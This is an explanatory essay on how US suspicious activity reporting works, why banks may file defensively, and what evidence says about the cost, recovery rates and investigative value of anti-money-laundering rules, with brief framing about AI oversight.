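# Does anti-money-laundering reporting work, and what does it teach about AI oversight?

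## How does suspicious activity reporting work, and why do banks file so many reports?

Money laundering is the process of making the proceeds of crime look like legitimate income. A drug dealer might pay cash into a restaurant's account as if customers had spent it there, then move it between accounts until its origin is hard to trace. Governments try to make this harder with anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which require banks and other firms to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions. Critics think the system is expensive and stops little criminal money, but many investigators rely on it. Any scheme that asks private companies, including AI companies, to report danger to the state is likely to face the same argument.

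In the United States, the duties are based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* traces how they grew. At first, banks only had to keep records and report large cash transactions. Congress made money laundering a federal crime in 1986, and in 1990 the Treasury set up the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the bureau that receives the reports and makes them available to investigators. The suspicious activity report dates from 1996. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress extended the duties to more kinds of business and to terrorist financing. Abroad, much of the pressure to adopt similar rules comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989 that sets anti-money-laundering standards and rates countries against them.

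*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress, lists what a bank must do to comply. When a customer opens an account, the bank must verify the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. If the customer is a company, the bank must also find out who runs it and who owns a quarter or more of it. The bank must understand each customer's business well enough to recognise activity that doesn't fit it. It must also train staff, appoint a compliance officer and have someone independent test its whole anti-money-laundering programme. Finally, it must file reports, two kinds of which matter here.

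A bank must file a currency transaction report for any cash transaction above $10,000. FinCEN received 21.5 million of these reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A suspicious activity report, by contrast, requires judgment. A bank must file one when transactions reach $5,000 and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Act, or that the activity has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. Because the rule includes "has reason to suspect," a bank where no one suspected anything can still break it if a regulator later concludes that someone should have.

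### From a deposit to a report

Suppose a café that normally deposits about $3,000 of cash a week deposits $9,500 on each of four days in one month. Each deposit is too small to trigger a currency transaction report, and the café may have split up its cash for that reason. Splitting up cash to stay under the reporting threshold is called structuring, and is itself illegal. GAO divides what happens next into five steps. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, the manual for bank examiners, describes them in more detail. (The FFIEC is the council through which US bank regulators coordinate their examinations.)

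Reporting starts when a bank notices unusual activity. A teller may spot it, but large banks typically rely on software. The simplest programs apply fixed rules, such as flagging repeated cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000. More complex ones compare an account with its own history or with similar customers. The software produces an alert, which does not yet mean the bank considers the activity suspicious.

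In the second step, an analyst reviews the alert by comparing the deposits with what the bank knows about the café. The owner may have sold some equipment for cash or opened another branch, which could explain the deposits. The analyst does not have to establish that a crime took place, or which one, because that is the job of the police.

If no innocent explanation turns up, the third step is for a person or committee with authority to decide whether to file. The decision about the café is less clear than it may seem, because deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file. FinCEN (2026) explained in its April filing instructions that the bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid a currency transaction report. Officially, under the FFIEC manual, examiners should judge the bank's process for making these decisions, and should not criticise a single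 failure to file unless it is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

The fourth step is filing the report. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect, counted from when its review gives it grounds for suspicion rather than from the software's alert. The form has boxes to tick and a free-text narrative in which the bank explains what looked wrong.

Finally, the bank keeps monitoring the account. If the deposits continue, banks have usually reviewed the account after 90 days and filed a follow-up report within 120 days of the previous one, though guidance issued in October 2025 gives them more flexibility. The bank may also close the account, unless it agrees to a police request to keep it open.

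Federal law forbids the bank to tell the café's owner, or anyone else involved, that it has filed a report. The bank must refuse even a subpoena for the report unless it comes from law enforcement or a regulator. The law also shields the bank from civil liability for reporting a customer, including for reports below the dollar threshold that it files voluntarily. There are good reasons for both rules, but together they leave few people who might complain about a bad report.

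### How many reports

The table combines the early counts from FinCEN's *The SAR Activity Review* (2008) with later ones. The last count comes from *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), a summary of FinCEN data by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. All counts are for calendar years.

| Year | Suspicious activity reports | From banks and credit unions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
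| 1996 | 62,473 | 62,388 | FinCEN |
| 2002 | 281,373 | 273,823 | FinCEN |
| 2007 | 1,250,439 | 649,176 | FinCEN |
| 2014 | 1.7 million | not given | Judge and Kashyap |
| 2019 | 2.3 million | 1.1 million | GAO |
| 2022 | 3.6 million | not given | Judge and Kashyap |
| 2025 | 4.1 million | 2.2 million | Forvis Mazars |

Part of the growth comes from new kinds of filer. Money services businesses, such as firms that wire money abroad, had to start reporting in 2002. They filed 5,723 reports on their own form that year and 209,512 the next. But banks and credit unions alone now file about 35 times as many reports as in 1996. Ten institutions filed about 48% of all reports in fiscal 2023, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), so a policy change at a few big banks can move the national total.

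Some sources give higher totals than these. FinCEN's annual review puts fiscal 2022 at 4.3 million reports and fiscal 2025 at 4.8 million. Fiscal years end in September, but that accounts for little of the gap. *SARs Report for 2024* (Simons, 2025) cites an explanation from Jim Richards, who used to run financial-crime compliance at Wells Fargo. He says FinCEN's online statistics count only original reports, while the annual totals also include corrections and follow-ups, which he estimates add 20 to 22%. The 2023 figures fit this explanation, since the annual total of 4.6 million is 21% higher than the online figure of 3.81 million. FinCEN's own note on the online tool, *Suspicious Activity Report Statistics (SAR Stats)* (2020), mentions only that the tool counts reports by identification number, which doesn't confirm Richards's explanation. Either series can be used to follow a trend, but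 switching from one to the other partway through creates a false jump of about a fifth.

### Defensive filing

One explanation for the growth is defensive filing, or reporting a weak suspicion mainly to avoid punishment for not reporting it. Suppose a report costs a bank $200 in staff time and a punished omission costs it $1 million. Filing is then cheaper whenever the chance of punishment exceeds 1 in 5,000. Doubling the penalty would halve that threshold to 1 in 10,000. The report's usefulness to the police doesn't affect this calculation. Richards also told Simons that he had never heard of a penalty for filing too much, and that every sanction over these reports was for missing or late ones.

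The economist Előd Takáts worked out what this incentive does to the information in the reports. The model of Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, has one bank, one government and one transaction, and it rests on five assumptions:

- The bank cannot fit everything it knows into a short report, so the government learns only whether it filed.
- The bank pays a fine for failing to report laundering that the government later prosecutes, and never for reporting an innocent customer.
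- The bank is never certain. Any transaction could be laundering.
- The bank has two jobs, monitoring and reporting, and both cost money.
- Nobody can check afterwards what the bank knew at the time.

Let α be the share of transactions that are laundering, and δ the chance that monitoring gives the right signal about any one of them. If the signal is reassuring, the transaction may still be laundering, with probability

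β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ).

A bank that doesn't report such a transaction pays the fine F only if the transaction was laundering and the government uncovers it without a report (probability I₀). So the bank will report even transactions that look clean once the expected fine, β₀ × I₀ × F, exceeds the cost of a report.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 transactions are laundering, and monitoring classifies 90% of both laundering and innocent transactions correctly. It flags 9 of the 10 laundering transactions and 99 innocent ones. If the bank reports only these, it files 108 reports, and one in twelve involves laundering. Of the 892 transactions it didn't flag, one is laundering. If the government uncovers a tenth of unreported laundering, the bank's chance of being fined for not reporting any given one of the 892 is about 1 in 8,900. If a report costs $200 and the fine is $1 million, reporting saves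 the bank money only when that chance is above 1 in 5,000, so it doesn't report them. A $2 million fine lowers the threshold to 1 in 10,000, and the bank reports all 1,000 transactions. The police now receive reports on all ten laundering transactions instead of nine, but they can no longer use the reports to tell which transactions are more suspicious, because the bank has reported every one.

A fine can also be too low, in which case the bank does not bother to monitor. In the model, then, prosecutions first rise with the fine and later fall back to where they started. Takáts finds the overshoot worse than having no fine, because the bank now pays for monitoring and paperwork that inform nobody. A range of fines that works exists only if monitoring is cheap enough relative to reporting. Writing m for the cost of monitoring a transaction and c for the cost of reporting one, the condition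 is

m ≤ c(1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ).

With the numbers above, m can be at most about eight times c.

Governments could reduce excessive reporting by lowering fines, or by promising banks with a good reporting record a period without them. They could also charge a fee for each report and return the money to the industry as a whole, so that each bank has a reason to file fewer reports but banks as a group lose no money. In the example, adding a $200 fee to the $200 cost of a report brings the threshold back to 1 in 5,000, even with the $2 million fine. A less intuitive result is that fines should go down as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will then investigate harder and be more likely to discover an omission, so the same fine gives the bank a stronger incentive to report.

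Reports may become cheaper to file, which would encourage banks to file more of them. Richards, whom Butler also interviewed for *More SARs, not better ones*, expects AI agents that draft reports to guarantee more reports, but not necessarily better ones. If software cut the cost of a report from $200 to $20, a report would be worth filing to avoid even a 1-in-50,000 chance of a $1 million penalty.

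### How much of the growth is defensive?

Takáts offers suggestive but thin evidence for the model. American fines and filings both rose steeply from the late 1990s, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks seemed to be filing regardless of suspicion to stay out of trouble. But the evidence covers only one country over about eight years, and prosecutions may have fallen partly because prosecutors had other priorities after September 2001.

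By contrast, a better-controlled study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), used confidential Italian data to compare banks before and after AML inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports afterward, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. This result can still fit Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reporting until fines pass a certain point, because the Italian banks may not have reached it. But a rising count is not in itself a sign of crying wolf. The model's first assumption is also too strong for the real system. Actual reports contain names, account details and a narrative, and investigators can search the database for a suspect, so a useless report does less damage than it would if someone had to read every report in order.

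Banks may also report more because there is more suspicious activity to report. Check-fraud reports rose from about 350,000 in 2021 to 683,000 in 2022 and have stayed near that level. Simons attributes the rise mainly to criminal rings that steal checks from the mail. Reports of financial exploitation of the elderly more than doubled between 2021 and 2023. Better software also detects more suspicious activity. Inflation plays a smaller part. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1996 while the $5,000 reporting threshold has not changed, but a FinCEN analysis that GAO cites found that doubling the threshold would have removed only 21% of the suspicious activity reports filed in 2018.

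Judge and Kashyap conclude that the available data cannot separate defensive filing from real growth in fraud and detection, and they seem to be right. Banks have a clear incentive to over-report, and people in the industry describe acting on it. But a wave of check theft has also given banks more real fraud to report, and nobody has published an estimate of what share of the 4 million reports banks would not have filed if they didn't fear regulators.

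A high national count of reports doesn't mean that any particular bank is watching its customers. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to federal charges that included conspiracy to launder money. According to the Justice Department, the bank's automated monitoring had left out about 92% of its transaction volume, some $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. American firms filed a record 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the fiscal year of the plea. FinCEN imposed a civil penalty on TD on the day of the plea, and the agency's penalties for that fiscal year totaled more than $1.3 billion across three cases. The largest fine on Takáts's list, two decades earlier, was $50 million.

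TD Bank saved money by skimping on monitoring, which in the model's terms is the opposite problem from crying wolf. This makes lower fines, the simplest of Takáts's remedies, look risky. They would give banks less reason to report everything, but they would also make it cheaper to skimp on monitoring. A fee on each report would at least discourage weak filings without reducing the penalty for failing to monitor.

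## How much criminal money does the system stop, and at what cost?

Ronald Pol, a former lawyer who became a consultant and researcher on money laundering, made the best-known attempt to compare what the rules cost with how much criminal money they help recover, in his 2020 journal article *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* By his calculation, criminals make about $3 trillion a year and the rules help authorities recover about $3 billion of it, so the interdiction rate (the share of criminal proceeds that authorities seize or confiscate) is 0.1%. Complying costs banks and other businesses about $300 billion a year, or $100 for every dollar recovered. Governments also fine businesses about $8 billion a year for breaking the rules, which is more than they recover from criminals.

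Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and the methods inconsistent, so his findings can't be definitive. He defends them by arguing that the gap between the rules' goals and their results is huge. The strength of that defence depends on how wrong the inputs could be.

### Where Pol's numbers come from

The $3 trillion figure is based on a study for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. In *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, Pietschmann and Walker (2011) pooled earlier estimates and put criminal proceeds at 3.6% of world GDP, or $2.1 trillion in 2009. Pol cites that study and the World Bank's GDP figures for 2017, when the world economy was worth about $81 trillion. Taking 3.6% of that gives $2.9 trillion, assuming crime grew in step with the economy. The pooled estimates ranged from 2.3% to 5.5% of GDP, which would be $1.9 trillion to $4.5 trillion in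 2017.

The $3 billion is close to the amount implied by the same UN study, which estimated that $1.6 trillion was laundered through the financial system and that authorities seize or freeze "probably around 0.2%" of it, or $3.2 billion. That $3.2 billion is about 0.1% of Pol's $3 trillion, so Pol's rate can be half the UN's even if authorities seized the same amount in both estimates.

But $3 billion looks too low. American authorities alone collected $4.4 to $4.6 billion in forfeitures in 2014, according to figures Pol himself used in *Ron Pol details his research revealing that anti-money laundering rules are almost completely ineffective*, an article about his earlier work. Adding the European Union's confiscations of roughly €1.2 billion a year brings the total to about $6 billion before counting any other country. The American figure fluctuates a lot, so it may have been higher than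 usual in 2014.

Pol's references on compliance costs include one survey by Thomson Reuters and three by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software. The three cover Europe (*The True Cost of Anti-Money Laundering Compliance*, 2017), the United States and South Africa. The $8 billion in penalties matches a count of $8.14 billion in fines worldwide in 2019. Another of his references predicted that 2019 would be a record year for fines, so that year's total may not be typical.

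### Other estimates of the interdiction rate

Europol, the EU police agency, surveyed national asset recovery offices and estimated in *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) that member states confiscate 1.1% of criminal profits, eleven times Pol's rate. The higher rate may not mean that Europe is better at confiscation, because Europol used a smaller estimate of criminal income relative to GDP than the UN did. Europol divided the amount confiscated by €110 billion, an estimate of what illicit markets in the EU earn, which is about 0.9% of the EU's GDP. The UN's figure for criminal proceeds is four times as large relative to GDP, and using it would lower Europol's rate to about 0.25%.

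Europol may, however, have underestimated how much money authorities freeze, because its yearly averages leave out the highest and lowest values that offices reported. The highest value from any one office was between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion in every year from 2010 to 2014, while Europol's estimate for the entire EU is only €2.4 billion a year. Freezing is provisional, and courts return some of the property, so these figures don't show how much Europe finally confiscated. But they do suggest that 1.1% could be a good deal too low, at least if €110 billion is the right total to divide by.

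National figures vary even more. In *Uncomfortable truths?* (2018), Pol used countries' own data and found rates between 0.1% and 3.3%. New Zealand's rate was the highest, but he notes that its estimate of criminal money left out some important sources. Dividing American forfeitures in 2014 by an official estimate of $364 billion in criminal proceeds gives 1.2%, but that estimate omits tax evasion and public corruption, among other things.

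Britain collected only 26 pence of every £100 of criminal income more than a decade after passing its main confiscation law in 2002, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Targeting the Untouchables* (2025). Authorities enforced more than 90% of court confiscation orders under £1,000 but only 18% of those above £1 million, partly because some orders were for sums that the state was never going to collect. Better reports from banks would not have fixed this enforcement problem.

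It is also unclear how much of the recovered money comes from anti-money-laundering rules. Police find some cash when they search houses, and victims report some frauds themselves. If half of all seizures would have happened anyway, Pol's 0.1% becomes 0.05%. But seizure figures leave out some money that governments recover by other means. Judge and Kashyap point to an American programme that offered reduced penalties to people who disclosed secret offshore accounts. Together with related initiatives, it brought in more than $11 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties from over 100,000 taxpayers. They treat this as evidence of what a well-run system is worth and of how much money the existing one had missed.

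The estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty, largely because researchers count different things as criminal income. Even at the highest rate, criminals keep more than 96% of their money. Pol's general point therefore holds, although his 0.1% figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

### What compliance costs

The usual source for the worldwide cost of compliance is LexisNexis's survey, which Judge and Kashyap cite for totals of $214 billion in 2020 and $274 billion in 2022. The next edition (LexisNexis Risk Solutions 2023), based on a survey of 1,181 compliance professionals, put the cost at $206 billion. That is a quarter less than the 2022 total, yet nearly all the institutions surveyed reported higher costs. The lower total and the reported increases can't both be right if the two editions measured the same thing. The surveys also cover "financial crime compliance",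 which is broader than anti-money-laundering work.

GAO's 2020 audit examined the 2018 costs of a much smaller group, 11 American banks. Direct compliance costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Eleven banks can't represent the industry nationally or globally, and GAO did not try to estimate a national total. But its figures are based on what particular banks did and spent, and they support the common complaint that the rules burden small banks more.

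GAO's percentages also provide a rough check on the vendor's total. If compliance took 1% of operating expenses everywhere, a total of $274 billion would imply that the world's financial institutions had operating expenses of $27 trillion, more than a quarter of world GDP. Even at 2%, their expenses would be almost $14 trillion. Compliance may cost more outside the United States, and GAO counted only direct costs, but the implied expenses are large enough to make $274 billion doubtful as a measure of what these rules cost.

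Part of this spending also serves other purposes. Banks need to know who their customers are to avoid fraud and bad loans, and they use much of the same staff and software to enforce economic sanctions. By March 2023 the United States and its allies had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians, and Judge and Kashyap think that banks' anti-money-laundering systems probably helped governments respond quickly. That $58 billion shouldn't be added to the criminal money recovered. But because the systems have these other uses, it would be wrong to charge their whole cost to the fight against laundering.

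The table shows how much firms spend for each dollar recovered, assuming criminal proceeds of $3 trillion. The recovery rates come from Pol, the UN and Europol. The last column shows the result if the true cost is a third of Pol's figure.

| Share recovered | Amount recovered | Spending per $1 recovered if compliance costs $300 billion | If it costs $206 billion | If it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
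| 0.1% | $3 billion | $100 | $69 | $33 |
| 0.2% | $6 billion | $50 | $34 | $17 |
| 1.1% | $33 billion | $9 | $6 | $3 |

The rules lose money in every cell, but a ratio of 3 to 1 would support a very different argument from a ratio of 100 to 1. The losses also don't settle whether the rules are worthwhile, because governments did not adopt them mainly to profit from confiscated property.

### Customers who lose their accounts

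The vendor's surveys and GAO's percentages leave out the rules' harm to customers. A bank may be fined for keeping a risky customer, but if it drops an honest one, it loses only that customer's business. Regulators told banks to weigh each customer's risk individually but also threatened to punish them for keeping customers who were too risky. According to Sharman (2025), in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, banks tended to respond by dropping whole classes of customer, a practice known as de-risking. His example is money remitters, the firms that many migrants use to send wages home.

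If the bank in the café example closes the account because it isn't worth the trouble, the owner has to find another bank. Because the report is secret, the owner may never get a chance to give an innocent explanation for the deposits.

De-risking can affect entire countries. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) gives the example of South Sudan, which has trouble getting international finance and has received less development aid because it cannot meet FATF's standards. Nobody has credibly estimated what such harms cost worldwide, so cost estimates generally count them as zero.

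### Could a low rate be a sign of success?

Judge and Kashyap think the system does very badly when measured by the share of criminal money it captures, but they call this at best a partial measure of how well it works. If the rules deterred most criminals, there would be little money to seize, while a useless system might seize large sums because there was so much crime. They have no doubt that the American rules deter some crime, though they concede that imagining a world without the rules is speculative.

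This objection applies more to the amount seized than to the rate. Suppose deterrence had cut criminal income from $6 trillion to $3 trillion, and authorities seized 0.1% in both cases. Seizures would have fallen from $6 billion to $3 billion. We therefore can't tell from a 0.1% rate whether the system deters a great deal of crime or none.

An expected loss of one dollar in every thousand gives a dealer no reason to quit. Any deterrence would have to come from the risk of prison, or from laundering becoming so difficult and expensive that crime pays less. The second effect should be visible in how launderers work and what they charge.

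Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering has become rarer, harder or more expensive. An earlier review, by Levi and Reuter (2006), in *Money Laundering*, found only weak evidence about the effect on crime itself, and that evidence suggested no major effect. These findings are probably the best answer to the objection that the system works by deterrence, but the data are so poor that a moderate rise in the price of laundering could easily have gone unnoticed. Nazzari and Reuter acknowledge that any verdict has to be tentative, and they do find evidence that the system helps enforcement against criminal enterprises.

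The effect might be small partly because many criminals hardly need to launder money. As Sharman notes in summarising the review, a drug dealer paid in cash can spend it on more drugs and everyday expenses without using a bank. The UN study's estimates for cocaine fit this. Pietschmann and Walker calculated that about 92% of wholesale profits were available for laundering in 2009, but only 46% of retail profits. The $3 trillion in Pol's calculation includes money that never reaches a bank, so the interdiction rate is an unfair test of banks. But even if banks stopped all the criminal money that reached them, many criminals would be unaffected.

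Pol and the 2025 review by Nazzari and Reuter both judge the results poor but disagree about the cause. Pol calls blaming banks for bad implementation a "convenient fiction" and thinks the fault may lie in the design. Nazzari and Reuter blame implementation more: major banks have repeatedly failed to meet their obligations, regulators have supervised them badly, and the countries that pushed for the system have not applied all of it at home. The United States, for example, did not extend the duties to lawyers. TD Bank, which left most of its transactions unmonitored, fits Nazzari and Reuter's explanation. But if banks keep breaking the rules after decades of fines, their incentives are arguably part of the design problem too.

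FATF's vice-president, Jeremy Weil, responded to the review at a conference in January 2025. According to Sharman, he called the system a work in progress and said FATF's next round of country evaluations would emphasize effectiveness more. Someone also objected that nobody knows what the world would look like without the rules. That is true, but the same objection applies equally to the claim that the rules work.

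### Why the effect is so hard to measure

Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) argue in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?* that very little effort has gone into finding out whether the rules achieve their goals. No credible estimate exists of how much money is laundered, globally or in any one country, or of most of the harms the rules are meant to reduce. Without a starting figure, nobody can tell whether those harms have gone down.

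The UN study cites research suggesting that drug abuse costs society about twice what traffickers earn. If the same were true of all crime, which is a big assumption, preventing $150 billion of criminal income, or 5% of Pol's $3 trillion estimate, would avoid $300 billion of harm. That would be enough to cover his entire estimate of compliance costs. But estimates of criminal income range from $1.9 trillion to $4.5 trillion, so a 5% fall or rise could go undetected. Pol's figures therefore can't rule out that the rules prevent enough crime to justify their cost, even if authorities never confiscated a dollar.

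People who run the system don't agree on what it is for, either. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, asked policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors around the EU about its goal, and they gave a range of answers besides reducing money laundering. In a large consultation by the compliance industry's professional association, one of the most basic requests was for authorities to state more precisely what the rules should achieve.

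### Comparing countries with stricter and looser rules

A better approach is to compare places or periods with stricter and looser rules, but few studies do this. The broadest, *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025), used the timing of FATF's evaluations. FATF evaluates each country about once a decade, on a schedule it fixes in advance, and countries make more than 85% of their compliance improvements during the three-year evaluation period. A country's turn on the schedule therefore works somewhat like a random push towards stricter rules. The study compared countries undergoing evaluation with countries that were not, and followed them for four years.

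Detection of money laundering rose by 31%, but the study found no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud. Cross-border trade fell by 3.7%, while foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%, perhaps because investors found the stricter countries safer.

The rise in detection is evidence that pressure from FATF changes what authorities do. It is weaker evidence that crime became less profitable, because a government under evaluation has an incentive to bring more laundering cases. The lack of an effect on other crimes is also hard to interpret. Fracassi and colleagues point out that crime statistics are noisy and that four years may be too short to show an effect. Stricter rules could also deter some crimes while exposing others, leaving the recorded number unchanged.

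Narrower studies have found that tougher enforcement in Colombia reduced deposits by criminals, but that banks then lent less to unrelated businesses. In the United States, strict rules moved lending from small banks to large ones. A comparison across countries found less laundering where regulation was stricter, but this is only a correlation. It also depends on measuring laundering, which Levi and his co-authors say nobody can do credibly.

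This evidence doesn't show what would happen if a country abolished its anti-money-laundering rules. FATF and its regional partners assessed 194 jurisdictions, nearly every country, in their latest completed round, so researchers have almost no countries without such rules to compare against.

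## Do the reports help investigators, and what did the 2020 reforms change?

Even if the rules recover little criminal money, they may help the police, as Nazzari and Reuter accept. The most systematic evidence on how investigators use the reports is a survey in GAO's 2020 audit.

GAO surveyed a random sample of 5,257 of the 42,309 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies: the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, Homeland Security Investigations, the Secret Service, the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the US Attorneys' Offices, which prosecute federal crimes. About 57% responded. The questions covered 2015 to 2018 and mostly asked about all Bank Secrecy Act reports together, so the answers combine suspicious activity reports with currency transaction reports and several rarer forms.

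An estimated 72% of staff who conducted investigations used the reports for that work, compared with 59% of those who started investigations and 44% of those who worked on prosecutions. In investigations, 95% of IRS staff used the reports, compared with 63% of Secret Service staff. Among staff who had worked on fraud, 89% used the reports for those cases. Only 27% of those who had worked on human trafficking did so, perhaps because the suspicious activity form had no separate category for it until 2018.

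People who use the reports were probably more likely to answer the survey. But even if everyone who didn't answer had never used a report, the share would be about 40% instead of 72%. The survey may also have missed some use. An investigator might learn from a report where a suspect banks and then subpoena the account records. The prosecutor sees those records but often not the report, which is confidential. At the FBI, a central system searches all the reports and passes on the results, so an agent may not know that a lead came from a bank's report.

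### Could investigators have found the information elsewhere?

Investigators might search a database simply because they have it, so widespread use doesn't prove that the reports add much. GAO came closest to testing whether they do when it asked users if they could generally have gotten the same information another way.

| Type of work | No other source | Yes, but less efficiently | Yes, about as efficiently | Don't know |
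|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting investigations | 47% | 33% | 7% | 13% |
| Conducting investigations | 41% | 36% | 6% | 17% |
| Analysing crime trends | 44% | 31% | 10% | 16% |
| Prosecutions | 34% | 46% | 5% | 14% |

GAO defined efficiency by the number of investigative steps. Without a report, an investigator who wants a suspect's financial records must first find out which banks the suspect uses, perhaps through surveillance or an informant. A prosecutor then helps obtain a subpoena for each bank, and the records may reveal more banks to subpoena. An official at one agency said this can take weeks or months. A suspicious activity report identifies the bank at the start, and the bank must hand over its supporting documents without a subpoena.

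These answers are good evidence that the reports save time. They are weaker evidence that the reports help solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved, because the question was about information, not whether cases would have failed without the reports. Only people who used the reports answered it, and they had to imagine investigating without them. Their answers also varied with their work. Among those who used reports to start investigations, 63% at the IRS said they had no other source, compared with 33% at the Secret Service.

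### How many reports lead to anything?

More than 83% of the cases that IRS criminal investigators recommended for prosecution had a related Bank Secrecy Act filing. But this figure and GAO's both come from starting with investigators or their cases and looking back for a report. Finding out whether a typical report is useful requires starting with the reports and counting how many contributed to a case.

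The two calculations can give very different answers. Suppose an agency recommends 2,000 prosecutions a year, and 83% of them have three related suspicious activity reports each. Those add up to about 5,000 reports, or roughly one in 800 of the 4.1 million that American firms filed in 2025. A related filing also doesn't necessarily help. If a suspect owns a busy restaurant, the bank may have automatically filed dozens of currency transaction reports on it, and investigators may have learned nothing from them.

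The share of reports that are used also varies widely, depending on what counts as use. FBI officials told GAO that their computers search 100% of reports. FinCEN, which can track when an agency views or downloads a report, said in December 2019 that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60% of suspicious activity reports. Far fewer lead anyone to contact the bank. The median was about 4% at eight banks that answered a 2018 survey, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *Exemptions to Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2021).

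The Bank Policy Institute lobbies for large banks, which would like to file fewer reports. It gave the 4% figure while arguing that FinCEN had underestimated the cost of reporting. It said one member spent more than $111 million a year on its suspicious activity programme, while FinCEN estimated less than $108 million for all banks together. Eight banks are also a small sample, although the largest banks file a large share of all reports.

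Follow-up here means a subpoena, a request for the documents behind a report, or a national security letter (a demand for records that the FBI can issue without a judge). This definition leaves out cases where an investigator gets everything needed from the report itself or uses it to rule out a suspect. It also includes requests that led nowhere. So the share of useful reports could be higher or lower than 4%.

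Even a low rate can produce many leads. If the 4% rate held for all 2.2 million reports that banks and credit unions filed in 2025, about 88,000 would have led to a request. So the investigators who value the reports and the bankers who think most of them lead to nothing could both be right.

The evidence of waste is stronger for currency transaction reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counted about 167 million of them from fiscal 2014 through 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal over that decade. Some agencies search copies of the database on their own systems. Including reports opened that way, agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's reports during 2023.

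The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies have generally opposed higher thresholds because they would lose information. Their concern is reasonable, because nobody knows in advance which cash deposits will matter in an investigation five years later. But so few of the reports are ever opened that this seems a weak reason not to adjust the threshold. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed.

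Some reports may go unused because the people who could use them can't search for them themselves. In 2018, about 85% of federal law enforcement agencies had direct access to FinCEN's database, but fewer than 1% of local ones did. Local police can ask for a search, but GAO's 2020 audit found that few did, and that some may not have known about the reports.

### Why banks get so little feedback

Banks hear about their mistakes from regulators, who cited Bank Secrecy Act violations at about 23% of the banks they supervised each year from 2015 to 2018. But banks seldom hear which reports were useful, and often the only sign is a request for more information. The bank in the café example has some idea of the consequences of not reporting another month of deposits, but it may not know whether anyone read its last report. Better feedback would help banks that want to write better reports learn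 how, though it would not remove the incentive for defensive filing.

FinCEN has limited information to pass on about how the reports are used. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely did not collect data on how they used the reports or how the reports affected cases. FinCEN also doesn't track the searches that the FBI and the IRS, two of the largest users, run on their own copies of the database.

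### What became of the 2020 Act

Congress had already tried to fix this with the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021. The act provided for national priorities to guide banks, yearly statistics from the Justice Department on how agencies used the reports, more feedback from FinCEN, and a register of who really owns American companies.

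The statistics were supposed to include how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the Justice Department contacted supplied them. The department said that agencies' data systems made it hard to connect a report to the outcome of a case. Its first annual report relied on descriptions and on figures that FinCEN already had. It left out two agencies that did track some uses, because the department had no procedure for following up on its requests.

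GAO has since closed both of its 2022 recommendations as implemented. The department surveyed its agencies on what they could record, brought in its statistical official, and put more statistics into its second report, for fiscal 2022. But GAO concluded only that the department "may be able to" provide further statistics in future, which falls short of a routine count of the cases that reports helped to solve.

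FinCEN met the feedback requirement mainly through existing work, such as publishing alerts and analyses of criminal trends. In September 2026, for example, it analysed 33,904 reports linked to investment scams that overseas criminals run with digital assets. The reports described about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a law firm's summary of new rules. An analysis like this can help a bank recognise future scams, but it doesn't show which of the bank's own reports helped.

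The national priorities have had less effect than Congress intended. In 2026, regulators were still proposing to require banks to include them in their risk assessments.

### The register of company owners

Criminals can hide behind a shell company, a firm that exists mainly on paper, if nobody has to say who owns it. The register was meant to prevent this. It took effect in January 2024 and originally covered tens of millions of companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Now only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must report, and they need to name only their non-American owners.

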